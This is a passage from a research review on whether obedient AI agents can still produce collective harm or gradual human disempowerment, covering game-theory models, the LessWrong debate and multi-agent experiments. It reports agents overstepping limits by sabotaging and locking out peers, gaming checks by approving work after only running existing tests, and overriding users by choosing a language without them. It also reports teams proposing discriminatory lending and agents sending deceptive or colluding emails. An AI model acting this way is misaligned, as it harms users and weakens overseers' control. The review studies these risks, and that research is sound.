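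The loss can be far greater than that. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent shares its principal's preferences and pursues them perfectly, the only equilibrium can be almost as bad as possible. In a more extreme review dilemma, for example, both firms get 99 if they keep their reviews and 1 if they drop them, while a firm that drops its review alone gets 100 and its rival gets 0. Each firm still does better by 1 if it drops its review, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1 instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that the loss can be just as large even when the agents' preferences are almost identical, provided that the agents have enough options.

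These proofs show that such games exist. When Sourbut and colleagues generated games at random, however, principals did better on average as their agents became more aligned and more capable, so control was still worth having. They also observe that agents in a true prisoner's dilemma have no better option than to defect, and that agents with better ways to cooperate would not have been in one. On this view, the two firms' problem is that they lack a way to commit themselves, such as an enforceable contract.

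### Firms that automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, apply the same logic to jobs. When a firm replaces workers with AI, it saves on wages, but the workers it lays off have less to spend. The firm keeps the whole saving, while the lost sales fall on every firm in the industry.

Suppose ten firms pay workers 10 for each task, and AI can do the same task for 7. Workers spend half of their wages on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs find no other income. Each automated task then saves a firm 3 and costs the industry 5 in sales. Competition spreads that loss evenly across the firms, so the firm that automates loses only 0.5 and gains 2.5 overall. If all ten firms automate, each saves 3 per task but loses 5. In the simplest version of the model, where every task is equally easy to automate, every firm replaces all its workers, which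 leaves both firms and workers poorer.

AI in this model is cheaper labour that does what its owner wants and makes no decisions. The firms can foresee the whole result, so better forecasts from truthful AI advisers would not stop them from automating. More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it does. In this example, a monopolist would bear all of the damage and would not automate.

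Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stress that this differs from a failure to coordinate, which firms could solve by talking. A firm that had agreed not to automate would gain by automating anyway, whereas the two countries in the cyber crisis would have no reason to break an agreement to wait. The paper also considers giving every worker an AI agent to bargain with their employer. This would not solve the problem, because rival firms, which take no part in the bargaining, bear most of the lost sales.

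A basic income or a tax on profits would not change a firm's decision either, since neither affects whether automating one more task pays. Retraining and giving workers shares would help only partly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task equal to the harm it does to other firms. In the example, the tax is 4.5, which turns the firm's gain of 2.5 into a loss of 2. They write that only such a tax can correct the problem, but the six policies they compare do not include a legal limit on automation. With either a tax or a limit, a government could control the outcome when no firm can, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

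The result depends on what happens to the workers who are replaced. If they moved into better-paid jobs, each firm's automation would increase its rivals' sales, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because people who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting falls in income. They accept, though, that economies have often created better jobs eventually. The model has only one industry and one period, and in its basic form the owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. It measures losses in money, so it leaves out the benefit to consumers of lower prices when AI increases output.

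Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their model identifies a weakness in how markets work, and do not claim that the trap has already taken effect. Evidence of it would be falling profits in industries that are laying off large numbers of workers, since technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. In the model, the problem is worst where many small firms compete and use the most capable AI. They suggest that researchers start with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where AI is already replacing workers. When they wrote in March 2026, layoffs were not yet large enough for the fall in profits to show.

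## The argument that society can drift while every AI obeys

Game-theoretic models show that obedient AIs can produce a result that all their owners dislike, but each model covers only one market or one crisis. For humanity to lose control, something similar would have to happen across most of society and be very hard to reverse. Since at least 2019, researchers have described how this might happen, but they disagree about whether the AIs would have to be misaligned.

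### Earlier versions of the argument

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world in which humans slowly lose control because AI is best at pursuing goals that people can measure. It is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train it to persuade people than to help them find the truth. Christiano expected companies and governments to get better and better at pursuing such measures, until human reasoning could no longer compete with sophisticated manipulation. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the paper by Kulveit and colleagues as further support for this prediction.

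But the AIs in Christiano's story are misaligned. If a police chief wants less crime and only gets fewer crime reports, the AI is not doing what the chief intends. If the chief merely wanted better figures before an election, a perfectly obedient AI could provide them without making the city safer, and the problem would be the chief's goal.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger distinguished one person delegating to one AI from cases with several people, several AIs, or both. They argued that solving the problem of delegation for one person and one AI would not solve it for many of each. Later writers adapted their term "single-single" into "single-single alignment", which means roughly that each AI is intent-aligned with one person or organisation.

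Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells a story in which many companies use AI to automate their management, and the fully automated ones outgrow those that keep people involved. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and produce ever more, until they use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it would continue whichever companies took part. If one company withdrew, others would take its customers.

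Christiano doubted that aligned AIs would let this happen. He argued that if they ran each company as its shareholders wanted, they would notice that the shareholders were heading for disaster and coordinate to avoid it. He had already proposed a related idea, the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with equally capable aligned AIs could copy any plan a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future. Much of the later debate is about whether Christiano was right.

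### Six claims about society

The paper by Kulveit and colleagues, whose authors include Krueger, makes the argument in six claims:

1. The economy, the state and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
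3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will have less influence of either kind, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Drift in one system can make drift in the others worse.
6. If the drift continues in several systems at once, humans will probably end up disempowered, and may eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive.

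Kulveit and colleagues use "explicit alignment" for the influence people exert through votes and purchases. "Implicit alignment" comes from society's need for people. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to fund schools and hospitals even if its ministers don't care about children or the sick, because healthy, educated people earn more and so pay more tax. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no large society has ever functioned without human workers.

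Institutions have often treated people terribly while depending on them, so that dependence protects them only weakly. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Duvenaud accepts this. But he thinks AI is different because bureaucracies and corporations have always had to keep some humans "happy and healthy enough to actually run them", which gave those humans at least some bargaining power.

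### The economy

In the United States, pay for work makes up more than half of all income, and household spending is roughly two-thirds of the economy. Businesses therefore depend on ordinary people to make things and to buy them. If AI did most of the work, wages might become a small share of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what wage earners want.

Suppose an economy has a total income of 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. AI then triples total income to 300, but total wages fall to 15. Workers' share of income has dropped from 60% to 5%, so they have much less say over what the economy produces, although nobody took away their right to choose what to buy.

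But if all the owners are human, humans still receive the whole 300, so a fall in wages would move influence from some people to others. For humans as a group to lose influence, something else would have to happen, such as AIs coming to own property, or owners leaving their money under AI management for so long that they no longer really directed it. The figures for wages and spending measure how much influence people now have through their work, but not where that influence would go if wages fell.

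### The state

A state funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has to keep them productive and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens were represented. They compare this with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil and so depend less on taxing their people.

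Many oil-rich states are autocracies, but political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

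The comparison with oil states may understate the danger. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, who might refuse to fire on a crowd or carry out an order, while a state with obedient AI in those jobs would not face such refusals. But Norway's example suggests that institutions that already work well can survive a change in the source of a state's revenue, and many of the countries adopting AI are democracies.

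In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud describes liberal democracy as an "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he is right, democracy could weaken once states no longer need such citizens. But people may keep an institution for reasons other than those that led them to adopt it, and voters who like having a vote will presumably try to keep it.

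### Culture

The argument about culture is that ideas have needed living people to spread them, which limits how harmful a successful culture can be. A sect that taught its members to give up farming and let their children starve, for example, would soon have no members. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly sceptical of the paper but praises this part of it. In Davidson's version, culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but that constraint will disappear once AI makes human labour obsolete.

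Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much artistic creation and even companionship. People could then spend more time with AI than with one another, and ideas could spread between AIs without passing through people. The claim that ideas would depend less on people to spread seems reasonable, but it does not show which ideas would replace today's or that people would dislike them. People could also use obedient AI to protect their beliefs and customs.

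### How drift might spread

The economy, the state and culture each offer people a way to correct the others. If AI pushed wages down, voters could elect a government that taxed automation, or consumers could buy only from firms that employed people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these remedies may fail because pressures in one system also spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising against the tax, and then become even richer.

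Interactions like this can be modest or disastrous, depending on their strength. Suppose that an initial loss of influence of 10 causes a further loss of k times that amount, which causes a further loss of k times the new amount, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is:

10 / (1 − k)

With k at 0.5, the total loss is 20. With k at 0.9 it is 100, and if k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Lobbying and propaganda are familiar enough that k is probably above 0, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how large it is. Its value could also change. If a scandal led voters to restrict lobbying, for example, k would fall.

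### Which steps need misaligned AI

| Step | Does it need misaligned AI? | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | No | History and comparisons between countries, which scholars dispute |
| AI replaces most human work | No, and reliable AI would speed it up | Forecasts and the incentives of employers |
| Institutions that need people less serve them less | No, but people must fail to correct it | The comparison with oil states |
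| AI pursues existing bad incentives harder | No, if its principal wants the reward | Familiar conflicts between profit and the public good |
| Drift spreads between the economy, the state and culture | No | Known cases of lobbying and propaganda, but no measure of their combined strength |
| Humans as a whole lose control | Disputed | Causal reasoning and thought experiments |

Nearly every step can happen even when each AI does exactly what its principal intends. A company can cut its wage bill by using obedient AI, and it would probably hesitate to use a rebellious one. The serious dispute is about the last step, because the earlier ones could still leave a small group of humans in charge.

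Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, makes this step easier to defend in his summary of part of the argument. He says AIs mostly work for companies, governments and other organisations that try to preserve themselves and that serve humans much less well than they seem to. Humans may lose power to these organisations if AIs are aligned with them. This could happen if a company's directors told its AI to pursue the company's growth, even at their own expense.

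This weakens the argument for human control at its second premise, which accepts a human organisation as a principal. An organisation is human today partly because people run it. If its AI took over all management and served only the organisation's stated mission, we might hesitate to call it a human organisation. A defender could require every AI to answer to an actual person, which would exclude Kulveit's case but also most AI that businesses now use.

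Duvenaud gives an example in which the principal is divided. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want its rules to promote world peace and others want them to promote national interests, so the rules become a muddled mix of both. Factions then compete to rewrite them, and the AI ends up helping one part of the state grow while everyone else loses influence. The AI could follow its instructions faithfully throughout, but the outcome looks more like one faction gaining power than all humans losing it.

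### The reply from obedient advisers

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the paper in a long exchange with its authors on LessWrong in 2025. He argued that if single-single alignment worked and took few resources, people could protect themselves by asking AIs for advice. If an AI predicted that a way of running a company or a country would take power from every human, he said, the people in charge would choose another.

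Suppose the directors of a shipping company are considering putting an AI in permanent charge, with instructions to make the company grow. Each director could ask a truthful adviser, "Who will control the company's money in twenty years?" If the adviser said no human would, the directors could still let the AI run the ships but keep the rights to replace it and to take the profits. Greenblatt thinks people with power will nearly always be shrewd enough to insist on keeping such rights.

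This reply avoids the prisoner's dilemma because the directors need only look after themselves, without trusting their rivals or making an agreement with them. Greenblatt expects selfish behaviour by shareholders, directors and politicians to keep most power in the hands of some humans, even without coordination. He thinks handing decisions to AI is fine, since what matters is "who ultimately gets to spend the profits".

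This would concede a lot, as the example of the ten freight brokers shows. None of them can bring back human review of contracts without losing customers, but they all still own their firms and can spend the earnings. Greenblatt could say that people might lose control of hundreds of such practices and still own nearly everything. He is therefore defending the claim that some humans will stay in control, and he accepts that power may be extremely unequal, that people may seize power with AI's help, and that bioweapons might kill huge numbers of people.

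Greenblatt also admits that his argument isn't conclusive. People seeking power could in principle harm one another so much that they all end up with almost nothing. But he sees no very plausible way for this to happen and does not think the paper describes one.

Another commenter made the same point by asking for a concrete story of how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power. The commenter also asked why no politician would win an election by promising to stop the economy from building golden statues of AI gods while people starved. The commenter doubted that AI-made media would fool everyone about the state of the world, and could not find a coherent way to fill all the gaps in the story at once.

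Earlier in the same discussion, one of the paper's authors had suggested that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that many chief executives don't understand most of it. The critic replied that shareholders still get the profits and can spend them as they like. The author also thought AIs might gain legal rights, and that their lack of such rights was the protection likely to fail first. If AIs could own property and work for themselves, humans could lose control of the economy. But those AIs would no longer have human principals, so this would not be a case of humans losing control while every AI obeyed a human principal.

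Some people who worry about gradual disempowerment have been persuaded by the reply that AI advisers could help prevent it. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* quotes an earlier scenario by the writer Matthew Barnett in which events go badly "despite near-perfect alignment, and no deception". Barnett put its probability no higher than 50%, mainly because people could ask AI to predict the outcome and suggest how to prevent it. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise thinks that asking an aligned AI to solve the problem could work, though he would not want to depend on it. He mainly worries that people may take irreversible steps before they ask, such as making very powerful AI available to everyone.

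### Whether intelligence makes cooperation easier

Greenblatt's directors can each save themselves separately, but other problems require an agreement. Duvenaud answered him on this point during a discussion of Mowshowitz's review. One commenter had argued that corrigible AI would prevent gradual disempowerment because it would extend its user's abilities, like prosthetic legs, instead of carrying the user around. Greenblatt agreed but said that Duvenaud and his coauthors probably did not. Duvenaud confirmed this, writing that even fully aligned personal representatives "won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems", though he added that he was not certain.

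Duvenaud sees the crux as whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. His example is a group of small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might compete to make commitments that the others could not undo, or the weaker ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear that it would eventually leave their states powerless.

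A race to make commitments can prevent a deal that would help everyone. Suppose two states can share a benefit of 10 if they agree to disarm. If one state irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 6, the other does best to take the remaining 4. Each state therefore has a reason to commit first. If both commit before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 12 and they get nothing. Smarter diplomats would understand this danger better, but they might also be quicker and better at making such commitments.

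AI diplomats could also make agreement easier, because they could draft terms in minutes and consider far more possible compromises than human negotiators can. They might also help check whether a state was secretly building weapons, although other AIs could help hide them. Duvenaud's example shows that excellent representation doesn't logically guarantee an agreement, but it isn't evidence about how often agreements would fail.

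In another comment, Duvenaud conceded that solving alignment might be enough, and that an AI aligned with one agent might well find ways to help that agent avoid a destructive race. He thought this depended on how hard it would be to coordinate. If it were very hard, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". This is a good response to the idea that warnings will be enough, since fishing crews can know that the fish are running out and still overfish.

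Duvenaud also compares the future to a forest of monkeys beside a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have humans who sincerely represent them. These representatives can see that the city is growing at the monkeys' expense, but they are too few and too poor to stop it. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then go broke paying rent. Other humans serve nobody in the forest and pursue their own growth, much like AIs without human principals. The story is therefore a warning about what could happen if only some AIs served humans, and it doesn't show whether humanity would keep control if all of them did.

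### Who would ask, and who would listen

When Greenblatt wrote that "we" would ask AIs for advice, Kulveit asked who "we" were. He argued that prime ministers and chief executives often serve the institutions they nominally lead. They get status and money in return, and mostly come to believe that what is good for the institution is right. Such a leader might never ask an AI whether the institution was becoming a danger to people, or might ask only how to make it stronger.

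Kulveit also imagined a citizen whose AI confirms that the country is on course for gradual disempowerment and that avoiding this would take massive government reform. The AI then declines to advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because overseers loyal to it are watching, and offers mental health advice instead. This could easily happen with real products, which follow their developers' rules as well as their users' wishes. But an AI that withholds help to satisfy the government isn't fully aligned with the citizen, so the example is mainly a reason to doubt that everyone will get the adviser Greenblatt describes.

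People may also ignore good advice. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that satisfies people's preferences will not create wisdom those people lack. For example, someone may want a long and healthy life but also want never to question a cherished belief that endangers it. An AI can't satisfy both wishes. If it leaves the belief unchallenged, it may still be obeying the person, even if they end up unhappy or dead.

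An AI could instead prioritize the wishes its principal would endorse after careful thought. Byrnes considers this possible but thinks the wisdom would then come partly from the developers, who would have decided which wishes should count most. Such an AI would also be less like a tool under its user's control and more like a guardian.

One answer to Byrnes is that people who ignore advice will lose influence to people who take it, so humanity as a whole would not necessarily lose any. Christiano made a similar argument about people who care little about the distant future. If humans owned 99% of the world's resources and spent only a tenth of them on influencing the future, while misaligned AI spent all of its 1%, the AI would have about 9% of the influence. That would be a serious loss for humans, but it would happen only once.

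Byrnes replied that some problems require nearly everyone to act wisely. If half of the relevant leaders let their AIs negotiate a treaty to keep humans overseeing AI, and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race to abandon oversight continues. The leaders who listened to their AI advisers would know why they were losing, as each of the ten brokers does. But a treaty among half the world's countries could still do a lot of good if those countries controlled most of the advanced computer chips.

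### Whether keeping humans in charge is expensive

Another defender of the paper proposed a simple model with two teams, each made up of humans and an AI. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing, on the condition that its humans are certain to stay in charge. The defender predicted that if only the more powerful team survives, it will be team A, and its humans will no longer be in power.

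Greenblatt thought team B would have to give up very little. Its AI could seek power in exactly the same ways as team A's and still defer to humans about how to use the resources in the long run. He suggested giving team B a random head start or delay of up to three months, so that each team began with an even chance. If alignment was solved, he expected team B to win almost half the time.

If alignment wasn't solved, team B might spend a month on safety work that had a 50% chance of success. It would then need a lead of more than a month to stay ahead, which it would have with a probability of 2/6. Its chance of both winning and keeping control would be:

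2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

Greenblatt regards that as a serious loss but attributes it to a failure to align AI. It is therefore not an example of humans losing power after alignment succeeds.

The disagreement is partly about whether team B falls behind once or keeps falling further behind. A company that loses 10% of its size and then grows as fast as its rival stays 10% smaller, but one that falls behind by another 1% every year will be about half its rival's size after 70 years. A human who approves one strategy a year may barely slow a company, while one who checks every contract could slow it a great deal. Companies can probably stay competitive under human control if people can keep that control through a few important decisions, but this would be much harder if people had to understand everything their AIs do.

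Keeping people alive also takes resources. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone takes about 1% of the world's economic output and would take a smaller share in a richer world. Another commenter replied that people want more than food, and that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take roughly all of today's output. If the economy became ten times larger, that would be only 10% of output. But spending that much might still put a country at a disadvantage against one that abandoned its people, so the same question about competition arises between states.

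### How fast and how likely

Kulveit and colleagues call the possible loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but they do not estimate how likely it is or how long it would take. Duvenaud gave a more conditional summary on LessWrong. He said the paper largely argues that a "sustained period of technological unemployment", without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation, would lead civilisation to serve people more and more poorly. Many people who expect aligned AI to help would agree with that, because they think alignment and cooperation will improve.

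Estimates of the timescale vary widely. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as davidad, who wrote in early 2025 that an irreversible loss of control through economic competition or psychological manipulation might be one to five years away. The career adviser Benjamin Todd suggested the process could take five to ten years. Mowshowitz thought the point of no return could arrive even sooner, and might conceivably have passed already. None of these figures comes from a model of how quickly institutions change. Speed matters to the argument because voters with thirty years to notice a problem can respond to it in several elections. A very fast change, however, would look more like an ordinary crisis than gradual disempowerment.

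Probability estimates also differ, partly because people are estimating different events. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, a broader outcome than gradual disempowerment. A commenter on LessWrong gave about 40% for something like gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power, two outcomes that Greenblatt would count separately. Davidson thinks total human disempowerment after alignment succeeds is far less likely than other AI catastrophes.

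*Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, a later LessWrong post, accepts the argument and calls gradual disempowerment one of the central ways advanced AI could fail. *The AI Layoff Trap* strengthens one part of the case with a formal model of firms that replace too many workers. But the owners in the model remain human and keep their firms, so it does not explain how the last humans would lose control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism that could greatly weaken most people's influence without any AI disobeying. Whether it could also disempower the people who own and direct the AIs depends mainly on how well they can cooperate and how much they would have to give up to stay in charge.

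## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Nobody can test the causal argument about society in a laboratory, because it concerns whole economies and states over many years. But researchers can test whether a small group of AI agents behaves as well as its members do alone. A direct test of the inference from obedient AI to human control would give each agent its own principal, confirm that every agent obeyed, and then check whether the principals could change the joint result if they disliked it. The main experiments so far measure only how well the behaviour of single agents predicts the behaviour of a group. Most give the agents one principal or none, and no human principal tries to steer the outcome, so they do not measure collective human control.

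### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together to reach it. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach a result that could be better for one of them without being worse for any other. By this definition the ten freight brokers are in conflict, although none of them is hostile. Collusion is cooperation that we don't want, as when shops agree to keep prices high.

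Miscoordination is most likely when one principal assigns several agents to a single task. Conflict is a risk whenever agents faithfully serve people who want different things. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI becomes more capable, but they think conflict and collusion could get worse, because there the agents' own goals work against the result we want.

One of their own experiments shows how agents can miscoordinate even when each does the right thing. They trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they described as telling drivers to pull over to the left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the trained pair failed in 31. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so testing one model among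 drivers from its own country would have revealed no problem.

### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of single agents with groups, and the source of the phrase "does not compose by default". Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to "AI organizations", which are teams of agents that have different roles, exchange messages and work towards a common goal. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. Each team had one client, so its failures are closest to miscoordination.

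Ten of the 12 tasks went to a simulated consultancy. In each, a client asked for a business proposal, and money could be made from the kind of conduct a US federal agency has punished, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The other two went to a software team. One was to write a program that recommends news articles, where false articles attract more views. The other was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

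Every result received a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. Seven AI models from different companies graded the proposals, using ethics questions that came from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and counted false articles and missed sepsis cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents did. In one scenario, which Shen and colleagues also describe in a blog post of the same title, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. The bank mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer people and members of certain minorities, who keep extending their loans. A single agent refused to target them and proposed a programme to improve customers' finances. An organisation proposed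 to find customers in low-income areas, offer them automatic refinancing, and document all this in case regulators objected. On this task, single agents scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while organisations scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

Single agents refused more often, and refusals get excellent ethics scores, so refusals might have explained the whole difference. Shen and colleagues removed the refusals to check. On the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, single agents led on ethics by 2.92 points with refusals and 2.27 without them, so refusals account for only about a fifth of the gap.

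The AI graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. To test this, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them whether a single agent or an organisation had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organisations' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a larger gap in the same direction. The raters were ordinary online workers, and only one of them rated each proposal, so there is no way to tell how much raters would have agreed with each other.

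### Narrow tasks and ignored warnings

Shen and colleagues identified two causes from the agents' messages. One is that dividing a task among agents also divides the information that would make someone worry about it, whereas a single agent always saw the whole request. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those who searched the web or projected revenue mostly just did their jobs.

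In one run of the news task, the client wanted at most 5% of the top 50 articles to be false. One agent in the team wrote documentation describing a system for limiting misinformation. Another wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were false. A single agent working on the same task also missed the target, but only 20% of its recommended articles were false.

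The other cause is that agents ignored warnings. When some consultancy agents objected to a plan, their colleagues didn't reply and then stopped including them in emails. In the software team, an agent that had written a more balanced method still approved a colleague's plan that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it fitted with their own. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a follow-up study, similarly finds that agents respect the boundaries of one another's work, so that safety goals for the whole system "fall through the cracks".

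These results are strong evidence that a model can follow its developer's rules when working alone and break them in a team. They are weaker evidence about obedience to a principal, because "aligned" here means adherence to Anthropic's constitution. The bank asked for higher profits and a defence against regulators, and the organisation of agents supplied both. The single agent refused, so by the standard of intent alignment it served its client worse. The news task is better evidence that intent alignment can fail in a group, because the client explicitly asked for little misinformation and the team produced a lot, although the single agent did not serve the client perfectly either.

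### Models with little or no gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model whose developers had specifically tested its safety as an agent. The table shows how far the organisations' average scores were above or below those of single agents.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
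| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and in the sepsis task. Organisations scored higher there while single agents scored about the same as before, so the gap did not shrink simply because Opus 4.5 was more cautious everywhere. In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and organisations equally, so the gap stayed the same.

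Better training of individual models can therefore carry over to groups, though a developer could not have assumed that it would. Averages may also hide rare failures. In two consultancy scenarios, about an election and a car plant, some Opus 4.5 organisations still produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

The GPT models showed no general gap. Single agents running on GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics, so teams had little room to score lower. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, and single agents frequently did better than teams on business as well. Because OpenAI did not train these models on Claude's constitution, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's Model Spec, and again found differences in only some scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1.

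Across 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, how ethically a team behaved depended mainly on the share of its agents instructed to ignore ethics, and less on how the team was organised. Shen and colleagues say that not all AI organisations are less ethical than single agents. All the models they tested were more than a year old by December 2026, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown. The study shows that teams can be less ethical than single agents, which is enough to justify testing teams separately, but it does not show that they usually are.

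### Facts that nobody passes on

Groups can also make bad decisions without doing anything unethical. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) includes an experiment in which four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts all four know favour the worse option. Each agent also knows something the others don't, and together these private facts show that the other option is better.

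A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5, the best model in this test, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models between 17% and 36%. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so for most models the discussion did not undo the misleading start. Human groups have the same weakness because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows. The agents shared a goal and were competent alone, so this is a clear case of miscoordination, but the experiment measured the accuracy of decisions and provides little evidence about who controls them.

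Anthropic warns against trying to fix this by making agents trust one another more. In another experiment, an agent relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied, and some models were too trusting. Making agents more willing to listen to a lone dissenter may also make them more likely to listen to a liar.

Working in a group can be useful. When 45 agents shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 software projects, they found 266, while agents searching separately found 21. The group used about four times as much computing and could search more of the code. In the parts of the code that the separate agents searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. The separate agents also found nine flaws that the group missed.

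### Three agents and one codebase

The agents in those tests were on the same side, but Anthropic also gave three copies of a model contradictory instructions, as if from three users who had not spoken to one another. Each agent had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model and let the agents work for four hours each time.

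Agents on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, and some locked the others out or disguised what they were doing. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting out the rest, or never settled, but 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some runs with Mythos models, an agent won by force and then gave up its advantage to make peace.

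This hopeful result goes against the worry that conflict will get worse as models become more capable. Anthropic is more cautious. It regards peacemaking as separate from other abilities and points out that a capable agent can also take forceful action more quickly.

These agents were probably not aligned in the first place. Someone who wants a program rewritten presumably doesn't want an assistant to sabotage colleagues, and Anthropic itself calls the behaviour misaligned. The agents followed the wording of their instructions at the expense of what a user would plausibly have intended. The experiment therefore shows that a test with one user can miss bad behaviour that appears when users disagree, but not that agents with intent alignment end up fighting.

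In many of the truces, the agents repaired the damage, explained the problem and asked for a human to intervene, which returned the decision to people. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest to see whose version of the program performed best. The agent writing in the programming language Rust won, and the others dropped their users' instructions and let it take over. This was peaceful and perhaps sensible, and an observer who counted only conflicts would have considered it a success, but the agents had decided which language to use without asking any of the users.

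### Competing for limited resources

Agents can get in one another's way without sabotage. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could not communicate with one another had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place about 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Asking often is a reasonable way for one agent to get its job done, and it might do no harm if no other agent did it. Anthropic measured congestion, and does not say whether the agents represented one principal or several.

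This happens partly because copies of a model think alike. When 30 agents running the same model began work on a computer game at the same time, 18 independently gave their first piece of work the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once. People would probably have varied more, and some might have waited while others rushed. Anthropic expects agents in real use to differ more than these did, because they will run on different models and know different things, but still less than people do.

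Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues that found a similar problem when AI agents shared a lake full of fish, a pasture, or a limit on pollution. Agents running on the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old. The study also measured whether the resource survived, and in a real fishery that would depend partly on whether anyone could impose a quota.

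Agents that trade for separate principals most closely resemble the brokers. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified 12.6% of the emails such agents sent one another in a simulated market as misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. These emails appeared in all 20 runs, although nobody had prompted the agents to behave badly. Better-performing models did not send more of them, and the study found no sign that stronger models took special advantage of weaker ones.

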